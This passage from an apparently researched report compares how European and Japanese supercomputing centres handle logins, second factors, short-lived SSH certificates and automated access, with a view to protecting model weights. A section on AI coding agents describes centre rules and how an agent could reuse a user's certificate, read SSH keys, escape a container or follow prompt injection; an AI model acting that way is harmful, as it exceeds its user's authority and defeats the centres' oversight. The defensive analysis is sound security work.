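| RWTH Aachen | 15 January 2024 | Password and second factor, then key alone | After 10 hours | 12 months |
| TU Darmstadt | 8 December 2025 (planned date) | Password and code, or key alone | Every password login | No limit given |
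| MPCDF | No date given | Password and code | Every new connection | Keys not accepted |
| Bochum | No date given | Key and web login | After 14 hours, or from a new address | No limit given |

Some other centres, including CINECA and the Flemish centre, VSC, ask for the second factor when they issue a short-lived certificate, according to Cineca's *Access to the Systems* and VSC's *Multi Factor Authentication (MFA)*. The Swiss national centre, CSCS, also requires a second factor, according to its *Multi Factor Authentication*.

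### Complaints, and what centres did about them

Users mostly object to the extra typing. The University of Cambridge's *MultiFactor Authentication (MFA)* guide says that a second factor "definitely increases the work required to login", but that going without one is "no longer acceptable". To reduce the typing, Cambridge, like MPCDF, suggests sharing one connection among many sessions. This is less secure, because anyone who controls the laptop while the connection is open can start a new session without a code. MPCDF restarts its gateways once a week, which closes any connection that somebody has left open for days. Connection sharing doesn't work with the SSH program built into Windows, so Windows users who want it need another program, such as PuTTY.

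Users have even more to type when each service has its own second factor. *Cluster security* (Cramer and Iglauer, 2024) announced Aachen's rule, and a reader called Jakob complained that he needed one token for the university's private network, another for the cluster and a third for a further service, which he said was hardly possible with a single hardware device. The computing centre promised to pass his comment on. A single second factor at the home university could serve all three, but the cluster would then depend on the university's login.

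Broken file transfers are a more serious complaint, because they can stop people's work. LRZ warned its users in 2023 that automatic transfers might fail. At MPCDF, the file managers that come with two common Linux desktops can't prompt for a code, so MPCDF tells users to switch programs, use its web-based file service or send the transfer through an SSH connection that is already open. Users of FileZilla, a popular transfer program, have to change a setting, and MPCDF advises them to limit the program to one connection at a time.

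Norway's centre waives the code for some file transfers. According to Sigma2's *One-time-pad (OTP) / Two-factor authentication*, users on the Norwegian research network can copy files to and from its login nodes with just an SSH key if they connect through a separate port. This is convenient, and the network restriction keeps out most strangers, but a thief of model weights only needs to copy files. A centre that wanted to protect checkpoints would do better to waive the code for uploads and require it for downloads.

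Introducing a second factor can be difficult. Freiburg planned to require one on the first of NEMO's two login nodes on 6 November 2023 and on the other two weeks later. It postponed the start by a week, then indefinitely because of a technical problem, and then set the dates at 29 November and 11 December, according to NEMO. Changing one node at a time was sensible because users who weren't ready could still log in through the other.

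### LUMI, JUWELS, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5

The only secret LUMI tells users to enter when they log in with a registered key is the key's passphrase. The passphrase doesn't count as a second factor because CSC can't check it.

GÉANT has published a design for the certificates that EuroHPC JU's newer projects use, and it requires two factors for terminal access. WAYF, whose software issues the certificates, describes only a login at the user's home organisation through MyAccessID. The platform may well require a second factor from every user, but the design alone doesn't establish that it does.

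CSC has done more to protect web logins. CSC (2025) urged all its users to activate a second factor as soon as possible, and is introducing it service by service. MyCSC already uses one, according to Fairdata, a group of Finnish research data services. This makes it harder for an intruder to register a new key for a Finnish user's account, but doesn't stop anyone from using a stolen key, because the SSH login never goes through MyCSC. Most other users register their keys in MyAccessID, where the second factor depends on their home institution.

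Jülich's optional one-time codes protect JuDoor and web services that use a Jülich account. An older version of the centre's notebook service could also remember a browser for a week, according to Jupyter-JSC. It is unclear whether Jülich asks for a code at an SSH login to JUWELS or JUPITER. The notebook guides don't mention one, but this is unsurprising because they are about web logins. If JUWELS doesn't require a code, its "from" clause still gives some protection against a stolen key.

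Barcelona Supercomputing Center describes logging in to MareNostrum 5 over SSH with a username and password, and no second factor. The textbook appendix *SSH Public Key Authentication* calls later logins with a key "fully passwordless".

| Machine | Second factor for SSH | Second factor for web portals | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, registered key | None mentioned | In use at MyCSC; up to the home institution at MyAccessID | CSC urged users to activate it in April 2025 |
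| LUMI, certificate | Part of GÉANT's design; practice unclear | Part of the same design | Platform opened on 15 April 2026 |
| JUWELS and JUPITER | Not established | Optional in JuDoor | Not established |
| MareNostrum 5 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None given |

The login guides for LUMI and MareNostrum 5 don't mention a second factor, which is fairly good evidence that neither requires one, because a centre that requires codes has to tell new users how to set them up. This is weaker evidence than a direct statement like that of Discoverer's operators, who say that none of their clusters supports a second factor on its login nodes. A EuroHPC project's protection therefore depends partly on which machine it gets, since Leonardo does require a second factor.

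If a centre doesn't require a second factor, a team can't easily add one itself. LUMI accepts RSA and Ed25519 keys, and its documentation doesn't mention hardware-backed ones. On MareNostrum 5, a team member could try adding a hardware-backed key, but a thief could presumably still log in with the account's password.

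## How do short-lived SSH certificates work, and how do automated jobs get in?

A stolen key registered with LUMI works until somebody removes it. On Leonardo, Alps and Roihu, users also need an SSH certificate, which expires within a day. They get one by logging in on a web page with a second factor. This works for people, but not for programs that run at night, when nobody is there to enter the second-factor code.

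### From a web login to a signed key

A certificate authority is a service that signs users' public keys with a private key of its own. Centres use different portals and programs, but a login goes roughly like this:

1. The user opens the centre's portal, or runs a small program that opens a login page in the browser.
2. The user enters a password and a one-time code.
3. The certificate authority receives the user's public key and looks up the username that belongs to this login.
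4. The authority adds the username, a start time and an expiry time to the public key, and signs the result. This is the certificate.
5. The user's computer stores the certificate beside the private key.
6. When the user connects over SSH, the login node checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that the certificate contains the username the user asked for, and that it hasn't expired.
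7. The user's computer proves that it holds the matching private key, as in any login with a key, and the session opens.

An administrator gives the login node the authority's public key once, and the node can then check every certificate the authority signs, so it doesn't need a list of users' keys. GÉANT's *SSH certs in a federated world* (2022), a set of slides, shows how to do this with one line of configuration. A second line makes the node ignore keys stored on the machine, since an old key could otherwise open the account without a certificate, much as happened on NEMO. New certificates also work immediately, without the delay that affects registered keys on LUMI.

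A certificate isn't secret, because it contains only a public key and some facts about its owner. To log in, a thief also needs the matching private key. At CSC and the Swiss centre CSCS, users normally have the same key signed again each day, so someone who copied the private key last year lacks only a current certificate. CINECA users' software instead creates a new key pair with each certificate, according to Talpo's *Introduction to two-factor authentication (2fa) on CINECA HPC clusters* (2023), so a private key copied last year no longer works.

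CSCS can also create the whole key pair on its own server and send the private key to the user. It now discourages this, because a private key is safest if it never leaves the machine where it was created.

### One certificate, field by field

CINECA prints a sample certificate in its login guide, with the user's details removed. It has nine fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it does |
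|---|---|---|
| Type | ECDSA user certificate | Gives the kind of key, and marks the certificate as a user's and not a machine's |
| Public key | A fingerprint | Identifies the user's key |
| Signing CA | A fingerprint | Identifies the authority's key |
| Key ID | The user's email address | Lets staff connect a login in the logs to a person |
| Serial | 841532770994081620 | Distinguishes this certificate from the user's others |
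| Valid | 12 May 2025, 11:55:24 to 19:55:24 | Sets the period in which it opens a session |
| Principals | The username | Lists the accounts it opens |
| Critical options | None | Can limit the certificate to certain addresses or one command |
| Extensions | Graphics forwarding, port forwarding, terminal | Lists what the user may do in the session |

The "critical options" field in CINECA's certificate is empty, so a thief who steals the certificate and its private key can use them from anywhere until the certificate expires. CINECA could list the allowed addresses in that field, which would work like the "from" clause on a JUWELS key.

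CINECA's certificates most likely last 12 hours today, the lifetime given in its instructions and in Talpo's slides from June 2023. The sample certificate lasts only eight hours, probably because it is old. The same page also shows an encoded certificate, which decodes to an eight-hour period on 15 February 2022. That period starts at 11:55:24 Italian time, the same time of day as in the readable sample, so somebody seems to have reused the 2022 output and changed the date.

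The encoded certificate also permits agent forwarding, a permission the readable one doesn't list. An OpenSSH login node won't forward an agent if the certificate lacks this permission, so leaving it out would protect users who forward their agents by habit. But CINECA tells PuTTY users on Windows to tick "Allow agent forwarding", so its current certificates may well permit it.

### Who issues certificates, and for how long

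CSCS moved early, holding a webinar on its second factor and new SSH key service on 5 December 2022 (CSCS, 2022). CINECA followed with Leonardo, which entered pre-production on 29 May 2023 with certificates as the only way to log in, as CINECA (2023) had announced four days earlier. CINECA planned to require certificates on its older machines next, Marconi on 13 June and Galileo100 on 27 June.

| Machine | Operator | Lifetime | Introduced | How users get a certificate |
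|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | CSCS | 1 day, or 1 minute on request | December 2022 (new key service) | Command-line program or web dashboard |
| Leonardo | CINECA | 12 hours | May 2023 | Command-line program that opens a browser |
| Roihu | CSC | 24 hours | 2026, with the machine | MyCSC portal or a helper program |
| Isambard-AI | BriCS | 12 hours | No date given | Command-line program that opens a browser |

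The launch of a new machine is a convenient time to start requiring certificates, because nobody has scripts that depend on the old method. CSC required them on Roihu from the start, but let people log in to its older machines, Puhti and Mahti, with just a registered key. Both are now closed, and CSC shut down their login nodes on 15 October 2026.

CSC's *Frequently asked questions about Roihu* explains that export rules and chip vendors restrict who may use advanced GPUs, even remotely, so CSC wants to be more certain that the people on Roihu are who it expects. It also mentions that someone could hack a user's computer and steal the key. These reasons have little to do with model weights. LUMI, which CSC also operates, has GPUs too, yet most of its users still log in with a registered key, possibly because LUMI is an older machine.

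CSC's *Setting up SSH keys* describes a helper program that users can run instead of signing keys in the MyCSC portal. The program prints a web link, and the user opens it, logs in, copies a six-digit code from the browser into the terminal, and enters the key's passphrase.

If a user loses a laptop at ten in the morning, a 12-hour certificate on it may stay valid until the evening. According to CSCS's *Using SSH*, users can list their certificates and revoke any of them by serial number, with immediate effect on all CSCS systems. They can create at most five certificates a day, which slightly limits what an intruder in the portal can do. The CINECA and CSC instructions describe no way for users to revoke certificates themselves, so users there would have to ask the help desk to block the account.

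Isambard-AI gives each person a separate account for each project, but its Clifton program fetches one certificate for all of them, according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*. Separate accounts can keep a mistake in one project from affecting another, though they do little against someone who steals the certificate and its private key. It is unclear whether BriCS asks for a second factor itself or leaves that to the user's home institution.

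### Certificates through MyAccessID

CINECA's certificates open only CINECA's machines. GÉANT has designed certificates that many centres can accept, using the MyAccessID identity proxy. The user doesn't need to create a key at all. According to GÉANT, the process runs inside an ordinary attempt to connect:

1. The user starts an SSH login, and the terminal displays a link or a QR code.
2. The user opens the link, perhaps on a phone, and logs in through MyAccessID with two factors.
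3. The terminal program receives an access token, a temporary pass tied to the user's identity, and sends it to the certificate authority.
4. The authority checks the token with MyAccessID and returns a short-lived certificate.
5. The login node checks the certificate, reads the user's MyAccessID identifier from it, and finds the matching local account.

The certificate contains an identifier that is the same at every centre, so each centre can keep its own usernames. This is convenient for someone with projects on three machines, but a stolen certificate may work on all three.

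The link in the first step creates a phishing risk. An attacker can start a login on their own computer and send the link to a user. If the user logs in with both factors, the certificate goes to the attacker's terminal. CSC's helper program is better protected because the user has to copy a code from the browser into the terminal, so the attacker would also have to persuade the user to hand over that code.

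The authority's private key is the most valuable secret in any such system. Someone who stole it could sign certificates for any user, with any expiry date. For MyAccessID, the Danish organisation DeiC keeps the signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but doesn't release its keys, according to WAYF. The German firm Hackmanit also reviewed the software favourably. An intruder who took over the service might still get the module to sign false certificates, but only until the operators regained control.

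GÉANT's 2022 slides showed a trial version of such an authority. By June 2024, the MyAccessID service was using certificates, according to GÉANT (2024). When the EuroHPC Federation Platform opened in April 2026, certificates became its normal way to reach a command line. They work on LUMI and on Arrhenius in Sweden. People on EuroHPC projects at Arrhenius receive an email with a link to instructions for logging in through the platform's certificate authority, according to NAISS's *How to login using the terminal*. Other Arrhenius users log in with a password and a verification code. It isn't clear how many other machines accept the certificates, or how many hours the certificates last.

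None of this helps users recognise the machine they are connecting to. GÉANT observes that almost nobody checks a login node's fingerprint. SSH has a second kind of certificate, which an authority signs to confirm a machine's identity, but CINECA's users still see warnings when Leonardo's shared address takes them to a different login node. CINECA's remedy is a command that fetches the nodes' current keys over the network and saves them, which stops the warnings but doesn't check that the keys are genuine.

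### What the shorter lifetime gains

Suppose a thief copies a private key from a laptop and nobody notices. If the key is valid for a year, the thief can use it for up to a year. If the key works only with a 12-hour certificate, and the thief copies both, the thief can use them for at most 12 hours, which is 1/730 as long.

The ratio is the same if the theft happens at a random moment, because on average half of each credential's life remains. The thief then has 4,380 hours with the one-year credential or 6 hours with the 12-hour one. For Roihu's 24-hour certificates, the ratio is 365.

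If the owner notices the theft and removes the key after 30 days, the thief has had 720 hours of access, 60 times as long as a 12-hour certificate would allow. This gap grows the longer a theft goes unnoticed, so short-lived certificates help most with the thefts that are hardest to detect, such as a key copied from an old backup.

At one gigabit per second, copying ALIA-40B takes about eleven minutes, so a thief could copy it 67 times before a twelve-hour certificate expired. A short lifetime protects weights from a thief who finds the key later, sells it, or first has to work out which machines accept it, but not from one who acts at once. Most of the keys stolen in 2020 would have been useless without a current certificate.

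### Intruders who stay, and sessions that stay open

The calculation assumes the thief takes the credential and leaves, but an intruder who stays on the user's laptop can use each new certificate the user gets.

If the user collects one on 220 working days a year, the intruder has 220 × 12 = 2,640 hours of access.

| What happens | Key valid for a year | 12-hour certificates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
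| Thief copies the credential once, and nobody notices | 8,760 hours | 12 hours | 730 |
| Thief copies it once, and the owner reacts after 30 days | 720 hours | 12 hours | 60 |
| Intruder stays on the laptop for a year | 8,760 hours | 2,640 hours | 3.3 |

Even the last ratio overstates the protection a certificate gives, because an intruder needs only one of those days to steal the weights. CINECA's program normally keeps the private key in an SSH agent's memory, where it is lost when the computer restarts. This makes the key harder to copy, but a program running under the user's account can still use the agent to sign a login.

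An open session can also continue after the certificate expires, because the login node checks the expiry time only when the session begins. Someone who connects 11 hours into a 12-hour certificate can stay connected past the 12-hour limit.

BriCS forbids users to leave sessions running on a login node with programs such as tmux, which keep a command line alive after the user disconnects, because this would bypass the certificate's 12-hour limit. Staff may end such sessions without warning. Isambard-AI also closes a command line that receives no input for 24 hours. A user who connected just before the certificate expired could therefore have a working session 36 hours after the last web login, and could keep it open longer by pressing a key now and then.

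CSC gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending tmux on Roihu for long file transfers so that a dropped connection doesn't interrupt them. Both positions are reasonable. A transfer of several terabytes may well take more than a day, and CSC's users had to move their data off two closing machines, but a project with unreleased weights would be safer under the BriCS rule.

Jobs last even longer, because the scheduler runs them under the user's account without checking for a certificate. On Roihu, a job can run for up to ten days, and revoking the certificate doesn't stop it.

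### An older idea

Short-lived certificates were in use before SSH supported them. In the 2000s, physicists and other researchers linked computing centres into "grids" and used a different type, X.509. A researcher held a personal certificate for about a year and used it to sign a proxy certificate, typically valid for 12 hours. The researcher's programs could carry the proxy between centres and act on the researcher's behalf. Japan's national supercomputing infrastructure also used grid certificates.

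Researchers signed the proxies themselves, with a long-lived private key on their own computers, so anyone who stole that key and its passphrase could make new proxies for the rest of the year. With SSH certificates, the signing key stays at the centre, and users have to log in to get a signature. CINECA no longer accepts X.509 certificates for logins, but still explains how to make proxies for outside services that need them.

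Proxies did solve one problem that SSH certificates bring back, which is how a program can identify itself when its owner is asleep.

### Programs that log in by themselves

Research groups have many uses for unattended access, such as fetching weather results every night or testing each code change on the supercomputer. When CINECA introduced certificates in 2023, it avoided the issue of automated logins at first by applying the new rule only to "personal users". Other centres have built separate login routes for programs.

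Karlsruhe allows what it calls command keys, which work at any time without the user entering a code. NHR@KIT describes them as "high-value targets" for this reason. Each key can run only one command, works only from one address or a small subnet, needs an administrator's approval, and expires after a month. Users must also create a separate key pair for it.

A key that works for a month lasts 60 times as long as one that works for 12 hours, but a thief can do much less with it. How much less depends on the command it permits. If the command uploads sensor readings into one directory, the thief can't use it to read a checkpoint. If the command starts a general file-transfer program, a thief who can also connect from the right address may be able to download anything the account can read. The administrator's review is valuable because a person can spot this difference.

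CSCS has service accounts, which belong to a project and not to a person's own login. According to CSCS's *Service Accounts*, a program gets in as follows:

1. A project member creates the service account in the CSCS portal and receives an API key, a long secret that the portal displays only once.
2. The member stores the API key where the program can read it, for instance in the settings of an automated testing service.
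3. The program sends the API key to CSCS and receives a temporary token.
4. It sends the token with a public key, and receives a certificate valid for one minute.
5. It connects over SSH. It needs a new certificate for each further command, but CSCS confirms that an interactive session stays open after the minute has passed.

A one-minute certificate that ends up in a log file is useless almost as soon as anyone can read it, so a thief would take the API key instead. With the API key, the thief can get as many certificates as they like, and can get them for their own key pair, because the program requesting a certificate chooses which public key to send. CSCS gives no expiry date for API keys and doesn't mention limiting them to certain network addresses, so a stolen one probably works until somebody replaces it.

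CSC moves automated programs off SSH altogether. It says its main route for "machine-to-machine robot account usage" is FirecREST, a web interface that lets programs submit jobs, manage files and transfer data without opening a command line. This makes it easier for a centre to control and record each kind of request separately. It doesn't necessarily keep weights safe, because the interface handles large transfers and works on project data as well as personal files.

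CINECA is testing another arrangement for software teams on Galileo100. When a developer saves a change to CINECA's own code-hosting site, the centre's machines fetch it and run the tests. Each job can run for at most ten minutes. This way, an outside testing service doesn't have to store a credential for the cluster. An intruder who gets into the developer's code-hosting account could still change what the tests do.

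### Has the long-lived secret only moved?

With short-lived certificates, human users still have two long-lived secrets, their password and the secret in their phone's code app. A thief needs both to log in, and the private key on the laptop is no longer enough.

A program that logs in unattended must be able to read some secret, and whoever can read the program's files can usually read that secret too, regardless of how long its certificates last.

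| | Karlsruhe command key | CSCS service account |
|---|---|---|
| Secret the program stores | Private key | API key |
| Lifetime of that secret | One month | No limit given |
| What it opens | One command | Any command the service account may run |
| Where it works | One address or a small subnet | No limit mentioned |
| Who approves it | An administrator, for each key | CSCS enables the feature, and a project member creates the account |

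Karlsruhe's design looks better for protecting weights because it limits what a thief can do with a stolen secret. CSCS's design is much more practical for a team whose tests run on a commercial cloud, where addresses change constantly and the commands are different each time. It also improves on the common habit of putting a researcher's personal key in a script, because the project can replace the API key without locking anybody out and can tell the program's activity from the researcher's in the logs.

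A service account belongs to a project and may have access to that project's files. The simplest precaution is to create service accounts in a project that doesn't contain the team's valuable weights.

### AI agents acting under a user's login

AI coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, raise the problem in a new form because they can write and run commands, including SSH commands, on a researcher's laptop. If the researcher collected a certificate at nine in the morning, the agent may be able to use it all day. The second factor is evidence that the researcher was present at nine, but not of who chose the commands run later.

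LUMI and BriCS both published rules for agents in 2026, and their rules differ in how much they allow. LUMI permits agents on the supercomputer and on a user's own workstation, even if the workstation holds the user's SSH keys. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, which adapts guidance from Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC*, forbids giving a password, key or other credential to an agent on a system the user doesn't control, such as an online chatbot. It also forbids setting up a server on LUMI that lets such an agent run commands. LUMI treats both as sharing credentials, which its terms of use already prohibit.

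On Isambard-AI, an AI agent has to stay on the user's own computer. It may suggest commands, but BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* asks users to check them, copy them into a terminal and run them themselves. Users may not run agents on the login nodes, give them a persistent connection, or share a password or private key with them. Bypassing the time limit on certificates, "including by AI agents", explicitly violates BriCS's access terms.

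In the United States, the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy allows an agent to run commands that a user has reviewed and approved, but prohibits it from submitting jobs on its own.

The BriCS rule is safer but hard to enforce. An agent normally runs with its user's permissions, so it can read the folder that holds the private key even if the user didn't mean to share it. The login node receives a valid certificate and a correct signature whether the user or the agent connects. Many users will also find it tedious to copy every command by hand, and doing so loses much of what makes agents useful. LUMI's rule is closer to what people do, and it makes them responsible for the result.

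For model weights, the main danger on LUMI is that an AI agent can read everything its user can. It may send file contents to the company that runs the AI model, or follow instructions hidden in a web page or software package (prompt injection). LUMI tells users never to process confidential data with an agent, and recommends running agents in a container, a closed environment that includes only the files the user has chosen. An engineer could leave the checkpoint directory out of the container, but would also have to keep out the SSH keys and the SSH agent, the program that holds them. Otherwise the AI agent could open a new session outside the container and read the checkpoints from there.

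## How do users log in to ABCI, Fugaku and other Japanese machines?

ABCI 3.0 users log in with long-lived registered keys, as most LUMI users do. ABCI differs more from European machines in how users get access. AIST, the national research institute that operates ABCI, sells computing time to companies as well as universities and ties accounts to organisations.

### Joining an ABCI group

An ABCI group begins with a contract between AIST and an organisation. Under AIST's terms of use, *国立研究開発法人産業技術総合研究所 共用高性能計算機ABCI利用約款* (2018), the organisation chooses one of its own people as Responsible Person, a role some newer English pages call "Supervisory User". The Responsible Person applies in the User Portal, and the research theme may be commercial. According to ABCI's FAQ, AIST normally answers within ten business days, but a review can take several months depending on the user's affiliation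 and purpose.

Once AIST has approved the group, each user receives an email about activating an account. ABCI's user guide describes three roles:

| Role | Whom they can add or change |
|---|---|
| Responsible Person | Can add User Administrators and Users, promote a User to User Administrator, and hand over their own role |
| User Administrator | Can add User Administrators and Users, and change who the Responsible Person is |
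| User | Nobody |

A User Administrator can therefore replace the person who appointed them. This helps if the Responsible Person suddenly leaves the company, but it makes an administrator's portal login nearly as useful to an intruder as the Responsible Person's.

AIST reviews each new member's eligibility before creating an account, according to its *ABCI のセキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2023), a security white paper for the previous machine, ABCI 2.0. AIST processes requests to add users within two business days. An intruder can't add an accomplice in minutes, but an accomplice with a plausible name and employer might well pass the review.

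ABCI's application form (*利用グループ申請*) requires the Responsible Person to confirm that they have seen identification for everyone in the group except AIST employees. A company card with a photo is enough if it names the employer and certifies the holder's identity. Otherwise the user needs a company certificate and a copy of a document such as a passport or driving licence.

This is a reasonable way to protect a company's own weights, because the company that would suffer the loss does the checking. It protects other groups less well, because a careless company can give a stranger access to the shared machines, and the stranger can then look for a software flaw that opens other people's files.

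Companies can also add staff from affiliates and business partners. ABCI's FAQ strongly recommends appointing a User Administrator for each of these firms, who can then apply to add more of its people. That suits a joint project, but it is risky for a group that stores valuable weights, because a supplier could bring in its own staff. An organisation can have several groups, so a company could keep its weights in a group without partners. Other groups can't read a group's data by default, but the group's members can change that setting.

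### Export rules and people who leave

AIST also has to know where its users live and whether they have certain ties to foreign governments or organisations, because Japan's export rules apply to the machine. Users who live abroad can have accounts after a separate review, which AIST repeats every year. Future students at Japanese universities can't apply until they arrive in Japan. A user who becomes a non-resident must stop using ABCI immediately, according to ABCI's *Customer Support* page.

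The Responsible Person and the User Administrators are responsible for removing people who leave. ABCI has one safeguard in case they forget, which is that groups have to apply for continued use each fiscal year, ending on 31 March. According to ABCI's application procedure, an account may become invalid if nobody applies to continue. The Responsible Person can also use the renewal form to delete people who have retired or graduated. If they forget to remove an employee who leaves in April, that person could keep access for almost a year, or longer if the Responsible Person renews the whole list without reading it.

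### Two logins with one key

A new ABCI user opens a link in an email and requests a verification code, which is sent to the same address. After entering the code, the user accepts the terms, chooses a password and can register a public key in the portal. In early 2025, before the ABCI 3.0 portal opened, users had to email their public keys. AIST stopped accepting emailed keys on 12 March and planned to open the portal on 18 March, according to ABCI (2025). A public key isn't secret, but an intruder could have forged a user's email address and asked AIST to register the intruder's own key. AIST's announcement doesn't describe how staff checked senders.

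Once AIST has the key, a login takes two steps:

1. The user's computer connects to the access server, a jump host, and logs in with the key. The user gets no command line there, only a message that pressing any key will end the session.
2. The connection carries an encrypted tunnel to an interactive node, ABCI's name for a login node. The user logs in through the tunnel, again with a key.

Users can also put a few lines in a configuration file and complete both login steps with one command. ABCI's sample configuration uses the same private key file for both steps. The second step therefore isn't a second factor, because a thief who copies the key file, along with its passphrase if it has one, can complete the whole login.

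Using a different key for each step probably wouldn't help much. The guide describes no way to restrict a registered key to one of the two machines, so a thief with either key could presumably log in to both.

The access server also prevents people on the internet from connecting directly to the interactive nodes, so flaws in the nodes' software are harder to attack from outside. AIST can monitor and block connections in one place. Because the user's own computer performs both logins, users don't need to store a private key on the access server or use agent forwarding.

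### What the portal protects

The white paper uses the same Japanese expression, 2段階 ("two-stage"), for the portal login and the SSH login, but the portal's two stages differ more from each other than the SSH login's do. According to *User Portal*, ABCI's guide to the ABCI 2.0 portal, the user enters an account name, receives a login link by email, and then enters a password. Someone who steals the password also needs access to the mailbox to log in.

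An intruder who controlled a user's email account was more dangerous. A user who forgot the password received a link and then a temporary password in a separate message. If both went to the same address, as the guide seems to suggest, the intruder could log in without the old password and register a new SSH key. It isn't clear whether the ABCI 3.0 portal asks for an emailed link or code at every login or only at the first.

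The white paper and the older portal guide mention no expiry date for keys and no limit on the IP addresses they can be used from. Users of the older portal could register up to ten keys. ABCI 3.0 accepts only RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 keys, so it appears to exclude hardware-backed keys, which OpenSSH treats as separate types. A team that wants to protect its keys with more than a passphrase therefore has few options.

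Users can also reach files through ABCI's cloud storage. In the older portal, they could create access keys for it, separate from their SSH keys. According to the white paper, people without an ABCI account can read stored data if its access rule is set to "any". A model checkpoint stored under that rule could leak without anyone stealing a login.

### Fugaku

RIKEN protects Fugaku's website better than its SSH login, according to RIKEN's *Supercomputer Fugaku Startup Guide* (2025). RIKEN emails each new user a client certificate, a file that identifies the user's browser to the website and contains a private key. The file's passphrase arrives separately, on paper or in a PDF. The user installs the certificate in a browser, protects it with a password, and can then open the website and register a public SSH key.

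The SSH login itself requires only the key and its passphrase, which RIKEN says should have at least 15 characters. RIKEN may suspend the login of anyone who uploads a private key by mistake.

Users can also add keys by editing the authorized_keys file on a login node, as on MareNostrum 5. An intruder with one open session can do the same to bypass the certificate. The guide dates from February 2025, so RIKEN may have changed these rules after the November 2026 break-in.

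Rikyu, another RIKEN machine, appears to have a more restrictive design. According to RIKEN's login guide, users register their keys through Open OnDemand, a web interface to the machine. The guide's SSH instructions don't mention a second factor either.

### HPCI and GakuNin

Fugaku and many university supercomputers belong to HPCI, the High Performance Computing Infrastructure, which gives researchers a common way to apply for computing time and log in. HPCI long relied on grid certificates. Users downloaded a proxy certificate from a central website, then connected to the participating centres with a modified SSH program. The certificates lasted up to 168 hours, according to HPCI's guide for Mac users.

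That is 14 times as long as a 12-hour certificate on Leonardo, and a stolen proxy could open its owner's accounts at several centres.

HPCI ended grid logins at 9 a.m. on 25 March 2025, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *HPCI Certification Authority* page. The institute, which ran the certificate service, closed the website that issued certificates and announced that it would revoke every certificate issued there. It directed users to Shibboleth and OAuth instead. Shibboleth is software for federated logins in a web browser. OAuth is a standard for giving a program a temporary token, so it can act for a user without knowing their password. In outline, the user proves who they are in a browser, a program on their computer obtains a token, and the login node accepts the token in place of a certificate.

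Osaka University offers its HPCI users this OAuth login and points them to a manual from November 2025. But adding OAuth doesn't necessarily mean removing registered keys. The April 2024 edition of Tohoku University's *ログイン方法と HPCI共用ストレージの利用方法* (2020) listed three login methods for HPCI users: a public key, a grid certificate or OAuth. Grid certificates stopped being an option when the grid service closed. If Tohoku still accepts public-key logins, a thief with a user's private key can log in without using OAuth.

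Japan also has a general identity federation for universities, GakuNin, which the National Institute of Informatics runs. It is similar to Haka in Finland and SWAMID in Sweden, and its members also commonly use Shibboleth. GakuNin seems to play only a small part in supercomputer logins. It doesn't appear in the login guides for ABCI, Fugaku or Miyabi, whose users get accounts from the centre that runs the machine.

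ABCI probably issues its own accounts because many of its intended users work at companies, although AIST's guides don't say so. An engineer at a car company has no university to vouch for them, so they couldn't log in through GakuNin, and AIST would still have needed a second system for companies if it had used GakuNin. AIST also wants people with two employers to have a separate account for each, which a federated login wouldn't necessarily ensure. The drawback of issuing its own accounts is that AIST doesn't find out when a university closes someone's account.

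### Where other centres ask for a code

Several Japanese centres now use one-time codes, but mostly on their websites. The clearest exception is Miyabi, which the universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba run through a joint centre called JCAHPC. Users must enter a password and a code on its portal before they can register a key. JCAHPC's *Miyabi へのログイン* (2025) explains that SSH logins need a code too, and that users have to set it up separately because the two systems use different codes. Someone who learned the secret behind the portal's codes therefore still couldn't produce the SSH codes. Users have to contact the centre to reset their codes.

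People who attend a programming workshop on Miyabi receive accounts for a month, but they must also install updates and scan their own computers for viruses first, according to the University of Tokyo's *お試しアカウント付き並列プログラミング講習会の手引き「Miyabiへのログイン方法」* (2025). The university refuses to admit anyone who hasn't, though it presumably has to take their word for it. The rule addresses the threat of an intruder already on the user's laptop, which codes don't stop.

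At Kyushu University, as at MyCSC, users need a one-time code to register an SSH key but, as far as the university's instructions indicate, not to log in with it. *Registering SSH Public Key* shows a portal that requires a password and a one-time password. In the university's example of an SSH login, the user enters only the passphrase for the key. Users of its supercomputer, Genkai, also have to set up two-factor authentication for Open OnDemand, where they can work on a login node through a browser, according to the university's login page.

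Like Isambard-AI, Kyushu gives each person a separate supercomputer account for each project. This offers little protection against a stolen key if its owner has registered it for all of their accounts.

| Machine | What protects the web portal | Second factor for SSH |
|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | Password, and an emailed code at first login | None mentioned |
| Fugaku | Client certificate and its password | None mentioned |
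| Miyabi | Password and one-time code | One-time code |
| Genkai, Kyushu | Password and one-time code | None mentioned |
| TSUBAME4.0, Tokyo | Not established | Not established |
| Kyoto University's system | Password and one-time code | Not established |
| Flow (不老), Nagoya | Multi-factor login | Not established |

TSUBAME4.0 users register a public key in a portal, according to Tokyo Tech's *Management of user information*. The university asks them to protect their private keys with a passphrase and warns them not to register someone else's public key. The entries for Kyoto and Nagoya come from Kyoto University's *Two-factor authentication login* and Nagoya University's *「不老」ポータルサイト 利用者ログインマニュアル 「多要素認証対応版」* (2025). Kyoto emails users their first code and then has them set up an app, so an intruder who had a user's password and access to their mailbox before the setup could register their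 own phone.

Of these seven machines, only Miyabi definitely asks for a code at the SSH login. Some of the others may do so as well.

### Break-ins and stored keys

AIST had a serious intrusion of its own in early 2018, into its email and internal systems. ABCI's terms of use date from July of that year, and AIST published the first version of its white paper in December. The current version of the white paper doesn't mention the intrusion, so there is no good evidence that the intrusion shaped how people log in to ABCI.

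The Fugaku break-in of November 2026 is more directly relevant to logins, because users had stored private keys for other institutions there. A thief with one of these keys would still need a one-time code to log in to Miyabi, but could log in to ABCI with the key alone if it had no passphrase.

The University of Tsukuba already had a *CCS security policy* that forbids users to store private keys on its supercomputers and requires a passphrase on every key. Users who have to log in through several machines must use agent forwarding instead. The same rule would have kept the key files off Fugaku, but agent forwarding has its own risks. RIKEN's Fugaku guide likewise presents agent forwarding as an ordinary option, without a warning.

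Some work makes stored keys hard to avoid. Qiskit Community, a group of quantum-computing developers, has a guide for people whose programs on a server called MDX send work to Miyabi. Users create one key on their laptop to reach MDX and a second key on MDX to reach Miyabi. An intruder on MDX could copy the second key, but because the keys are separate, it wouldn't also open the user's MDX account.

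### How Japan compares with Europe

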